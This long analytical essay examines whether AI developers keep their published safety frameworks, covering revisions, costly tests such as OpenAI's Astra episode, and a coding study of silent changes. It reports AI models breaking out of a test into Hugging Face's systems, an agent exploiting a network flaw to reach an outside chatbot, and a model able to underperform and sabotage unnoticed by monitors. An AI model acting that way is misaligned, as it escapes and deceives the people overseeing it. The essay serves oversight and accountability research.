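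The policy prompted Anthropic to expand its security work, but staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required, and much of the effort went into a few measures, such as limiting how quickly data could leave the company's network. The higher standards, which Anthropic had barely defined, mostly created pressure to conclude that models did not need them. Karnofsky concluded that a public target helps when it is ambitious but achievable, and does harm when nobody can see how to reach it.

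Karnofsky works for Anthropic, and nobody can check what the company would have done without the policy. Still, an employee who only wanted to defend it would hardly have volunteered the failures or admitted doubt about whether the jailbreak work deserved so much effort. If his account is right, a promise can change a company's conduct even though the company is free to rewrite it.

An aspirational promise looks the same as a ceremonial one on the day a company publishes it, because both describe something the company is not yet doing. Later versions are more informative, because they can show whether the company closed the gap between promise and practice by improving its practice or by lowering the promise. Anthropic improved its defences against jailbreaks until they met the standard, but it lowered its promise on protection against state-backed attackers.

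### Telling learning from retreat

A company that is retreating from a promise can also say that it has learned something. Its explanation is more believable if it gives its reasons well before the promise becomes burdensome, replaces the promise with something about as demanding, and keeps its new promises.

Anthropic's record on timing is mixed. It explained the problem with unilateral pauses in February 2026, when by its own account the situation it feared had not yet arisen. But its leaders already thought they might reach the next thresholds soon. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that less than nine months later, the company wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI research. Under version 2.2, a dramatic acceleration of AI research would have required at least protection against state-level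 theft.

The replacements were clearly less harmful to Anthropic's business than a pause, which could have lost it months of sales and its place among the leading developers. Version 3.0 instead introduced regular Risk Reports, which assess the danger from the company's models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". Karnofsky does not accept that a replacement should be equally painful, because he wants the most risk reduction for each unit of harm to the business. That may well be the right way to design a safety policy, but it does not help outsiders judge motives, because a company backing away from its safety commitments would also choose less harmful replacements for its business.

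The new promises have been in force for nine months, long enough for a first check.

Anthropic has kept to its timetable. It promised a Risk Report every three to six months, published the first alongside version 3.0 and released the second on 14 August, just inside the limit. The second, *Risk Report* (2026), begins by listing the changes to the policy since the previous report. It also disclosed a problem, which *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, highlights: an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Classifiers are central to the protections that Anthropic promises to maintain whatever its rivals do, so the company had fallen short of a promise that was still in its policy. Without the report, outsiders might never have known. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, on Don't Worry About the Vase, the blogger Zvi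 Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the reports, because Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

Anthropic has also met roadmap goals. By April 2026, it had launched ambitious security research projects and finished an internal study of how its data retention rules affected its safeguards. It replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. These achievements are modest, since starting a project is much easier than making it succeed.

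Anthropic has already weakened one new promise. In Version 3.0, it said that all staff with regular clearance would see the Risk Reports without redactions, and it relied on them to object if the public version left out too much. In July, it reduced this to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. The same revision required Anthropic to disclose where it had redacted the public version.

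Outside review has gone further than the policy requires. Anthropic must arrange a full review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but it gave METR access to both reports. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the first report that the risk from automated research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

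METR then reviewed the August report in two parts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even so, a veto is incompatible with version 3.0's terms for a full review, which let reviewers publish anything that is not confidential. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded a review on those terms but had not done so when the August report came out, as Mowshowitz noted.

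The second part was a harder test of candour. The public version of the August report said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two, which was roughly the point at which the company would cross its threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The central estimate there was just under two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

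METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its investigation, went further the next day and argued from the published findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in its policy.

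Anthropic had some excuse for caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

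But version 3.0 had promised reports that were "direct, candid, and informative", and the public wording concealed a doubt that Anthropic had expressed in private. Karnofsky had expected honesty to become easier once crossing a threshold no longer meant a pause. The August report suggests that lower stakes did not entirely remove the temptation to place a model just below the threshold. However, outsiders learned about the private wording only because Anthropic had shown it to METR, which the old policy would not have required.

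## The view that only costly moments can tell, and what companies did in them

Critics and defenders of the revised frameworks both judge a company largely by how it edits its promises and explains the edits. A third view holds that neither is good evidence, because a company can write almost anything without giving up much, and that outsiders learn whether a promise has any force only when keeping it requires a substantial sacrifice. Such occasions used to be rare, but there have been at least six since May 2025, involving Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Google.

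### Cheap talk, costly signals and tied hands

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can hold the sender to it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can carry information when the sender and the listener want similar things, and that it carries less as their interests diverge. An AI company and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, so the public can learn something from a safety framework. They are more likely to disagree about how much profit the company should give up to make a catastrophe less likely, so the public can probably learn less from a promise to pause, which would require giving up profit.

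A *costly signal* is more convincing because it is an action that would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. Michael Spence's 1973 example was education. Employers can learn something about a worker's ability from a degree if less able workers find degrees harder to earn, even if the course teaches nothing useful. An AI company might send such a signal by paying for strong security before any of its models needs it.

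A sender can also arrange to be worse off if it breaks a promise, as an army does when it burns the bridge it would need for a retreat. The political scientist James Fearon called this *tying hands* and contrasted it with *sinking costs*. A company that sinks costs has spent the money whatever happens next, while a company that ties its hands is penalized only if it breaks its word. Publishing a threshold ties a company's hands only to the extent that customers, staff, investors or courts would punish it for ignoring the threshold.

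In an invented example, two companies consider promising to delay any model that passes a danger threshold. Each has a 20% chance of building such a model, and a delay would cost $100 million in lost sales. The cautious company values preventing the harm at $150 million, so it would delay even without a promise. The opportunistic company values preventing it at only $20 million, so a delay would leave it $80 million worse off. Publishing the promise would earn either company $10 million in goodwill.

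| Penalty for breaking the promise | What the opportunistic company does with a dangerous model | Its expected gain from publishing the promise | Who publishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Releases it | $10 million | Both companies |
| $30 million | Releases it and pays the penalty | $10 million − 20% × $30 million = $4 million | Both companies |
| $100 million | Delays it | $10 million − 20% × $80 million = −$6 million | Only the cautious company |

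If the penalty is small or absent, both companies publish the same promise, and nobody can tell them apart until a dangerous model arrives. If the penalty is $100 million, the opportunistic company would have to keep the promise, so it doesn't publish one, and publication distinguishes the two companies immediately. But this works only if a dangerous model is reasonably likely to arrive. If the chance were 5% instead of 20%, the opportunistic company would expect keeping the promise to cost it $4 million, and publishing would still leave it $6 million ahead. Both companies would then publish the promise, although both would also keep it.

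However, a delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cautious company would delay even if it had never published a commitment. An outsider who sees the delay learns that the company is cautious, but not that the commitment changed what it did. A commitment matters only if the company would have acted differently without it, so in each real case we have to ask what else might explain the company's actions.

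### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

Anthropic had prepared for this. The previous October, it had published a non-binding outline of its protections against misuse, with four layers: access controls, real-time filters on requests and answers, later monitoring for threats, and rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks. The company had to build and run these safeguards, and it risked blocking legitimate biologists. But the safeguards were ready at launch, so it did not have to choose between keeping its promise and releasing the product.

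The security half of the promise is harder to judge, because Anthropic narrowed it eight days before the release to exclude sophisticated insiders. The old wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". After the change, Anthropic no longer had to protect a model against, for example, a skilled employee acting alone. The change clearly loosened the standard just before it first applied, though Anthropic called it a "minor revision". Anthropic may well have met the old standard too, but nobody outside the company can check.

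Anthropic would also have had to define the ASL-4 safety level and its tests by that day, but in March it had dropped its promise to do this in advance for each level. The company's public log for March listed a new commitment to re-evaluate its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, but left out the promise this replaced, so readers had to open a redline to find the removal.

When a journalist asked about the missing definition, Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and said that since October 2024 the levels had described sets of safeguards, not kinds of model. It added that its current policy specified which capabilities would require ASL-4. That is true, but the policy no longer included the detailed warning tests. So Anthropic protected the model against misuse as promised, but only after relaxing two other requirements that the same release would have tested.

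### Releases that fell outside the rule, according to the company

xAI, OpenAI and Google each left the wording of a rule alone and argued that the rule did not require more than they had done.

xAI had the clearest rule. It published a framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and replaced it in August, six months after the deadline it had accepted at Seoul. The August version contained the 50% limit on lying in the MASK benchmark, which xAI's coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, exceeded a week later. To xAI's defence that the limit did not cover coding models, Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. The defence would also be more persuasive if xAI had announced the exception before it had a model that needed one.

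xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher puts at 49% on the same test, just inside the limit. The threshold may have led xAI to make that model more honest, or to train it until it passed the test. It may also have been luck. One score cannot settle which.

The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex depends on the layout of a table. One column lists the safeguards OpenAI requires for a model with High cybersecurity capability. These include protections against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use inside the company, with no exception for models that cannot work alone for long. The next column, on the risks of such models, mentions long-range autonomy when it describes how a model might get round OpenAI's controls. OpenAI treated autonomy as a condition of the requirement. A second table partly supports both sides. It calls for a report on misalignment safeguards for any model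 with High capability in a tracked category, but under the heading of long-range autonomy.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Their reading is the more natural one. OpenAI's reading is also odd, because it would require the safeguards only once the company detected long-range autonomy, and the company had said, either to Gallagher's organisation or in its own report, that it had no robust way to measure this ability. To its credit, OpenAI conceded on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

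On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher's organisation asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests by Google had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

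If Google did run the further tests before the launch, it may have kept the promise as quoted, which covered evaluating the model but not publishing the results. The gap in public information lasted seven days, but the case is more informative than its size suggests because Google could have closed the gap easily. If a company will not wait a week or publish a document it already has, we have more reason to doubt its harder promises than if it had broken a promise to avoid a year's delay. Breaking a promise for that reason would show only that the company will not accept a delay that long.

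### OpenAI's Astra

The closest thing yet to a full test of a promise to stop development came in August 2026. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. At that level OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. No such standard existed when OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, and the company wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

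Taken literally, "specified" allows OpenAI to resume work once it has written down what adequate protection would be, even if it has not built that protection. Elsewhere the framework is stricter, requiring a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| July | Discovered that its models had broken out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet |
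| 7 August | Announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might be Critical; paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Classified Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

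OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the slowdown as required by the framework.

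Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The pause covered the latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described it as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety, and noted that the framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical level.

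The dates do not fit the conclusion that OpenAI paused because it had reached its threshold, as promised. On 18 August OpenAI wrote about the two-week pause in the past tense and reported that smaller-scale training was under way. If the two weeks were already over, the pause began by 4 August, before OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also places the pause after the Hugging Face incident and says the company used the time to strengthen its training systems.

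OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", so its accounts are not entirely consistent. But the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had an alarming accident and stopped to repair its defences. The cautious company in the example would have done the same even if it had promised nothing.

Other costs are easier to trace to the framework. Once OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it began monitoring every use of the model with tools, although its general rule covered only training and evaluation. It also imposed its strictest security on Astra work, and on 18 August a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. It said it took the extra Astra measures because of the possible Critical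 rating, and no other explanation fits as well. OpenAI also announced the finding within a day, though it could have continued testing without disclosing it.

Even so, this was much less than a halt to development. The large run, for future versions of Astra, resumed on 28 August, four days before OpenAI announced that Astra was definitely Critical. By the time of that announcement, OpenAI had already decided the safeguards were good enough, so it never had to hold back a model it had formally classified as Critical. OpenAI can fairly answer that it acted when it merely could not rule out the danger, which was safer than waiting for certainty.

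It is also unclear how much OpenAI gave up. It wrote that securing its research systems had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The release came 27 days after the first announcement, but OpenAI's posts do not include the planned release date, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those days were delay.

OpenAI also decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, makes a recommendation that OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. The company had some good evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tasks modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity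 abilities, at first to a small group of testers.

However, on the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. In August, OpenAI had named monitoring as one of the three safeguards its approach rested on. OpenAI argued that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break restrictions. That is a reasonable argument for release, but a stricter judge could have used the same results to argue for delaying it.

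OpenAI was also reorganising the people who did this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over how far the reorganisation went. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and designed protections against them. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson replied, adding that the research leaders for each risk reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report. Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams now take responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so the disagreement is partly about whether that arrangement still counts as a team. Either way, OpenAI could make the change without editing the framework's rules on who decides, so comparing versions of the framework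 would not reveal it.

The framework itself has hardly changed. On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" it, which *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported as a rewrite. Two weeks later, the link to the framework in *Path to Astra* still led to the page for the April 2025 version, so OpenAI had not made the update that it expected before reaching the Critical level. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November it issued *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its precautions from training to release, but it does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December.

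日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November document, describes a second stop in training at OpenAI. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to check it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August the company had said that staff who received its most serious alerts should pause the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If this was such an alert, staff stopped the work about two hours late.

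OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The framework required it to review safeguards that were not working as expected, but did not explicitly require it to stop. OpenAI has now twice halted important training for around two weeks, both times just after losing control of a model. These halts were costly and count in its favour, but they are better evidence that OpenAI responds to accidents than that it follows its thresholds.

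### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Unlike the companies that had argued a rule did not apply to them, Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, even though no one could yet have proved it.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for progress to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If the effective scale of training normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. The second is that Anthropic's models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

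Anthropic had made this test harder to meet, or at least ruled out easier readings of it. Under version 3.0, readers could take the doubling to mean researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic excluded that reading, calling the edit a clarification that did not significantly change the substance. But twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress, so the reading it kept is more demanding. The July revision also narrowed the test, by excluding cases where AI only made up for a slowdown. If Anthropic had been rewording the threshold to avoid ever meeting it, we would not expect it to announce four months later that it had met the threshold.

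The announcement also required much less of Anthropic than it once would have, because the company no longer promises to protect such models against state-backed thieves. Under version 3.4, it plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment, better internal attempts to break its safeguards, and reports on all of this with outside review. These are substantial projects, but several were already under way.

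So the declaration is good evidence of Anthropic's candour when little has to be sacrificed, as Karnofsky had predicted, but poor evidence of what the company would do if it had to sacrifice a lot. As a consequence of the declaration, Anthropic must arrange a full outside review if its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, covers models over the threshold and is heavily redacted. The policy did not require the much costlier pause in releases that Amodei announced later in November.

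### The White House pledges

People notice cases like these because something dramatic happened or a watchdog was looking. A systematic study would start with a list of commitments and check all of them. Wang, Huang and colleagues did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* for the eight pledges that companies made to the White House in 2023. Seven companies signed on first, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

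The researchers divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their wording. They then looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had done what it promised, making 480 judgments in all. They accepted only what a company had itself published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. A company scored a point for each part of a pledge that its documents showed it had kept.

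The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had had only five months. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, had the six highest scores.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored nothing. The third view would predict this, since good security is expensive and customers rarely see it. But companies also have the most reason to keep quiet about security, and they had not promised to publish their precautions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without leaving public evidence. They add that a pledge to guard model weights suited some signatories badly because they mostly do not develop models.

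The study therefore measures whether companies showed that they had kept their pledges, and its results cannot establish whether the pledges changed what companies did. Some of the questions are also easy to satisfy. A company earns a point if it "advances AI safety research", and most leading developers would have done some safety research without a pledge. The researchers recommend that future pledges define what counts as fulfilment and require companies to report on it, partly so that outsiders can see whether a company changed its behaviour after signing. None of the 30 questions covers what a company did when a pledge conflicted with a launch.

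### Commitments that have never fallen due

The main weakness of judging companies by costly moments is that most commitments have never faced one. OpenAI's framework contains three instructions to halt at the Critical level, one each for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level in any category. In the framework's nearly three years, only one of the three instructions has been tested, and only partly. This method therefore gives no evidence either way about whether OpenAI would follow the other two.

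Companies also have considerable control over which moments outsiders see. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra, and Deep Think attracted attention because Google advertised a remarkable score. If a company quietly decides that a model is just below a threshold, nobody outside may know about the decision. The known cases are probably not typical, and it is hard to say in which direction they are skewed, because watchdogs look for failures while companies publicise their restraint.

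A company that keeps a promise once may still break it when keeping it is harder. OpenAI released Astra less than a month after it first raised the alarm, so we learn little about whether it would accept a delay of a year, or any delay while a rival was about to release something better. Some of the most important evidence may also come too late to use. OpenAI's commitment to halt over biological weapons would first apply when it had a model that could help an expert create a new threat capable of killing millions of people.

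## Whether changes in commitments can be measured reliably

Companies are rarely in a situation where keeping a commitment would hurt them, but they have issued at least nineteen new versions of their frameworks, which anyone can compare. These revisions are reliable evidence only if careful readers find the same changes in them. Zhu made the first systematic attempt to test this. Readers seem to agree well on which promises a company loosened, but much less on whether the company admitted loosening them.

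### From two documents to a list of changes

Zhu first listed every version of each framework, using the companies' pages and announcements and copies in the Internet Archive. Zhu then computed a hash for each file, a short string that changes if any character in the file does, so that anyone can check they have the same text. Five of the twelve developers had published only one version and so had no history to study. Three known documents were missing, all early versions of Anthropic's separate compliance framework that the company had withdrawn from the site that hosted them.

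The next step was to split each text into commitments. A sentence counts if the company is its subject and it contains a verb such as "will", "aim to" or "may", or if it describes a standing practice in the present tense. Conditional promises count too, but descriptions of risks and reports of past tests do not. The codebook, the written rules for sorting sentences, ranks verbs by four levels of obligation.

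| Rung | Wording | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Must, will, commit to, or a plain statement of practice | "We test every model before release" |
| 2 | Intend to, aim to, expect to | "We aim to test every model before release" |
| 3 | May, could, consider | "We may test models before release" |
| 4 | Recommend, encourage | "We encourage testing before release" |

A change to a weaker verb is the easiest to spot, and a computer could search for it. But most of the material changes in the frameworks kept the verb and altered something else, such as which models a commitment covered or what had to happen after a bad result.

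Zhu then matched each commitment in the earlier version to the passage on the same subject in the later one, ignoring changes of numbering or position. Each earlier commitment received one of five outcomes: retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, or relocated to another document or to a section of non-binding recommendations. Later commitments with no predecessor counted as added. Under the codebook, a promise tightened in one respect and loosened in another counted as weakened and was flagged as mixed.

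Some of the rules depend on small differences in wording. If a company promises tests "including" four kinds of attack and later lists only three, the change counts as material because the list defined what the promise covered. If the four were introduced with "for example", dropping one is not material because the general promise still stands.

The last step was to compare each material change with the company's own account of the revision. A change counted as announced if someone who read only that account would learn which commitment had changed and in which direction. It counted as partly announced if the company mentioned the commitment, or a recognisable group it belonged to, without saying what had happened to it. Any other change counted as silent.

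### One revision worked by hand

Zhu found 39 commitments in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Google DeepMind strengthened ten of them, weakened or removed six and left 23 materially unchanged. It also added eleven, which makes 27 material changes. Google DeepMind announced 14 of these in its changelog, partly announced ten and omitted three.

There are two ways to turn these numbers into a rate of silent revision, depending on whether a vague mention counts as disclosure.

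Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes = (3 + 10) ÷ 27 = 48%

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 3 ÷ 27 = 11%

With only 27 changes, both rates are imprecise. The 95% interval is 31% to 66% for the strict rate and 4% to 28% for the lenient one. These intervals treat the revision as one result of a process that could have turned out somewhat differently. They do not account for unseen documents, since Zhu had almost every public version.

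On the strict measure, this was the best-disclosed of the eight revisions for which Zhu could calculate a rate. It was also the most lopsided, because Google DeepMind clearly announced the changes to eight of the ten promises it had strengthened but to none of the six it had weakened.

### What the counts show

Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of versions. The table combines xAI's four revisions, for which the company published no account.

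| Revision | Earlier commitments | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
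| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 175 | 43 | 23 | 22 | – | – |

Across the eight revisions with an account, 64% of material changes were silent on the strict measure (interval 59% to 69%) and 30% on the lenient one (26% to 35%). Companies clearly announced about a third of their material changes, vaguely mentioned another third and left out the rest. These rates exclude xAI. If its 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

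When companies changed an existing commitment, they weakened, removed or relocated it 75% of the time (interval 70% to 80%). This figure depends on two choices. The first is how to classify mixed changes, though weakenings would still make up 58% if every mixed change counted as a strengthening. The second, which matters more, is the exclusion of 173 new commitments. If these counted as strengthenings, the weakened share of all material changes would fall to 48%. That is probably too generous to the companies, since a new sentence saying that a company "may" do something also counts as an addition. Still, the frameworks gained nearly as many commitments as they weakened or lost.

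The counts also give a rough survival rate for wording. At a typical revision in this sample, companies left 43% of their earlier commitments materially unchanged, strengthened 14%, and weakened, removed or relocated 43%. But the rate varies widely between revisions. Microsoft kept 27 of its 40 commitments as they were, while Anthropic kept only nine of 69 when it wrote version 3.0. Whether a surviving promise is unusual therefore depends on how many others survived the same revision.

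The sample over-represents large rewrites because it omits Anthropic's five redlined revisions, most of them small, and two others. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions separately, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that 56 of the 61 commitments had not changed materially.

Longer explanations did not reliably make changes easier to find. Anthropic's account of version 3.0, at more than 14,000 words, had a strict rate of 67%, while Google DeepMind's 358-word changelog for version 3.1 had a lower, better rate. Companies that listed more separate items also tended to have lower rates, but the pattern nearly disappears once we adjust for how many changes each company had to report. Itemised changelogs did slightly better than prose announcements, at 61% against 70%, but eight revisions are too few to tell whether that gap is real. Of the 56 ways to label three of the eight as prose, 13%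 produce a gap at least as large.

### What the changes look like

Three edits to different frameworks show how the same kind of loosening can receive each of the three disclosure codes.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording | What the company disclosed | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" | Both phrases, in its changelog | Announced |
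| Microsoft | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | That it was "adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
| OpenAI | "Continue to enable external research and government access" | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Nothing on this point | Silent |

Meta's edit was much more important than Microsoft's, but it doesn't count as a silent revision because Meta announced it plainly. A company that openly deleted its entire framework would have a silent revision rate of zero.

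The best-known case of a company removing a number from a commitment is hard to classify. Google DeepMind changed its threshold for AI research from a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate to "historical rates", which Zhu coded as a weakening that the company had partly announced. But the doubling was only an example ("e.g. 2x"), and under Zhu's own rule for lists, a company can drop an example without changing the promise. The removal of the baseline years gives some support to Zhu's coding, but a smaller edit in the same sentence supports it better. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, while version 3.0 covered one that "has been used" to do so. Read literally, the new threshold applies only after the acceleration has happened, which makes it much less useful as a warning.

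Matching commitments across versions also takes judgment. Zhu matched Anthropic's original promise to pause to a passage in version 2.0 about acting promptly and using interim measures, and coded the change as a silent weakening. Anthropic did give itself more options before it would have to pause, but a promise to pause training remained in a different passage until February 2026. Someone who read only Zhu's entry might conclude that Anthropic had abandoned the pause sixteen months earlier than it did.

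### Files that changed under the same name

Comparing versions works only if each version is a single text, but developers replaced nine files without renaming them. Most of the differences Zhu found were trivial. Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft fixed words that had broken up on the page. More interestingly, xAI removed the abbreviation "AISI" from a list of organisations that had helped it choose topics for its biological weapons filter, but Zhu did not count this change as material because the list described past work.

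Meta published version 1.1 of its framework in February 2025 and by late March had replaced it with a different file, also labelled 1.1. The original covered models that "match or" exceed the most advanced ones. Meta deleted those two words, so a model that only equalled the most advanced ones was no longer covered. That is a significant exemption for a company trying to catch up with its rivals. Meta also changed the test for refusing to release a model, from whether the model would help bring about "a catastrophic outcome" to whether it would help bring about "a threat scenario". It is not obvious whether the new test is stricter.

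These edits can also mislead people who compare numbered versions. The earlier passage that Zhu quotes when comparing versions 1.1 and 2 refers to a catastrophic outcome, so it comes from the February file. A reader who compared that file with version 2 could date a change to April 2026 even though Meta had made it more than a year earlier.

### How far to trust the coding

A Claude model did the first round of coding, following Zhu's codebook. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45 and finding only one correction. But three fresh runs of the same model applied the "partly announced" label much more widely than Zhu had. Zhu re-read all 249 entries on which any run disagreed and had new instances of the model code them again without seeing the earlier answers. By the end, 125 disclosure codes had changed.

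The strict rate barely changed, from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, even though the text of the frameworks and changelogs stayed the same, so the 30% figure is quite uncertain. The corrections made companies look more open, which counts in Zhu's favour because Zhu had hypothesised that companies disclosed too little.

As a further check, Zhu gave 50 sampled entries to two other Claude models and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

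| Question | Alpha against Zhu's codes |
| --- | --- |
| Is the change material? | 0.94 and 1.00 |
| Did the commitment get stronger, get weaker, disappear or move? | 0.92 and 0.92 |
| Did the company announce it, partly announce it or omit it? | 0.59 and 0.60 |

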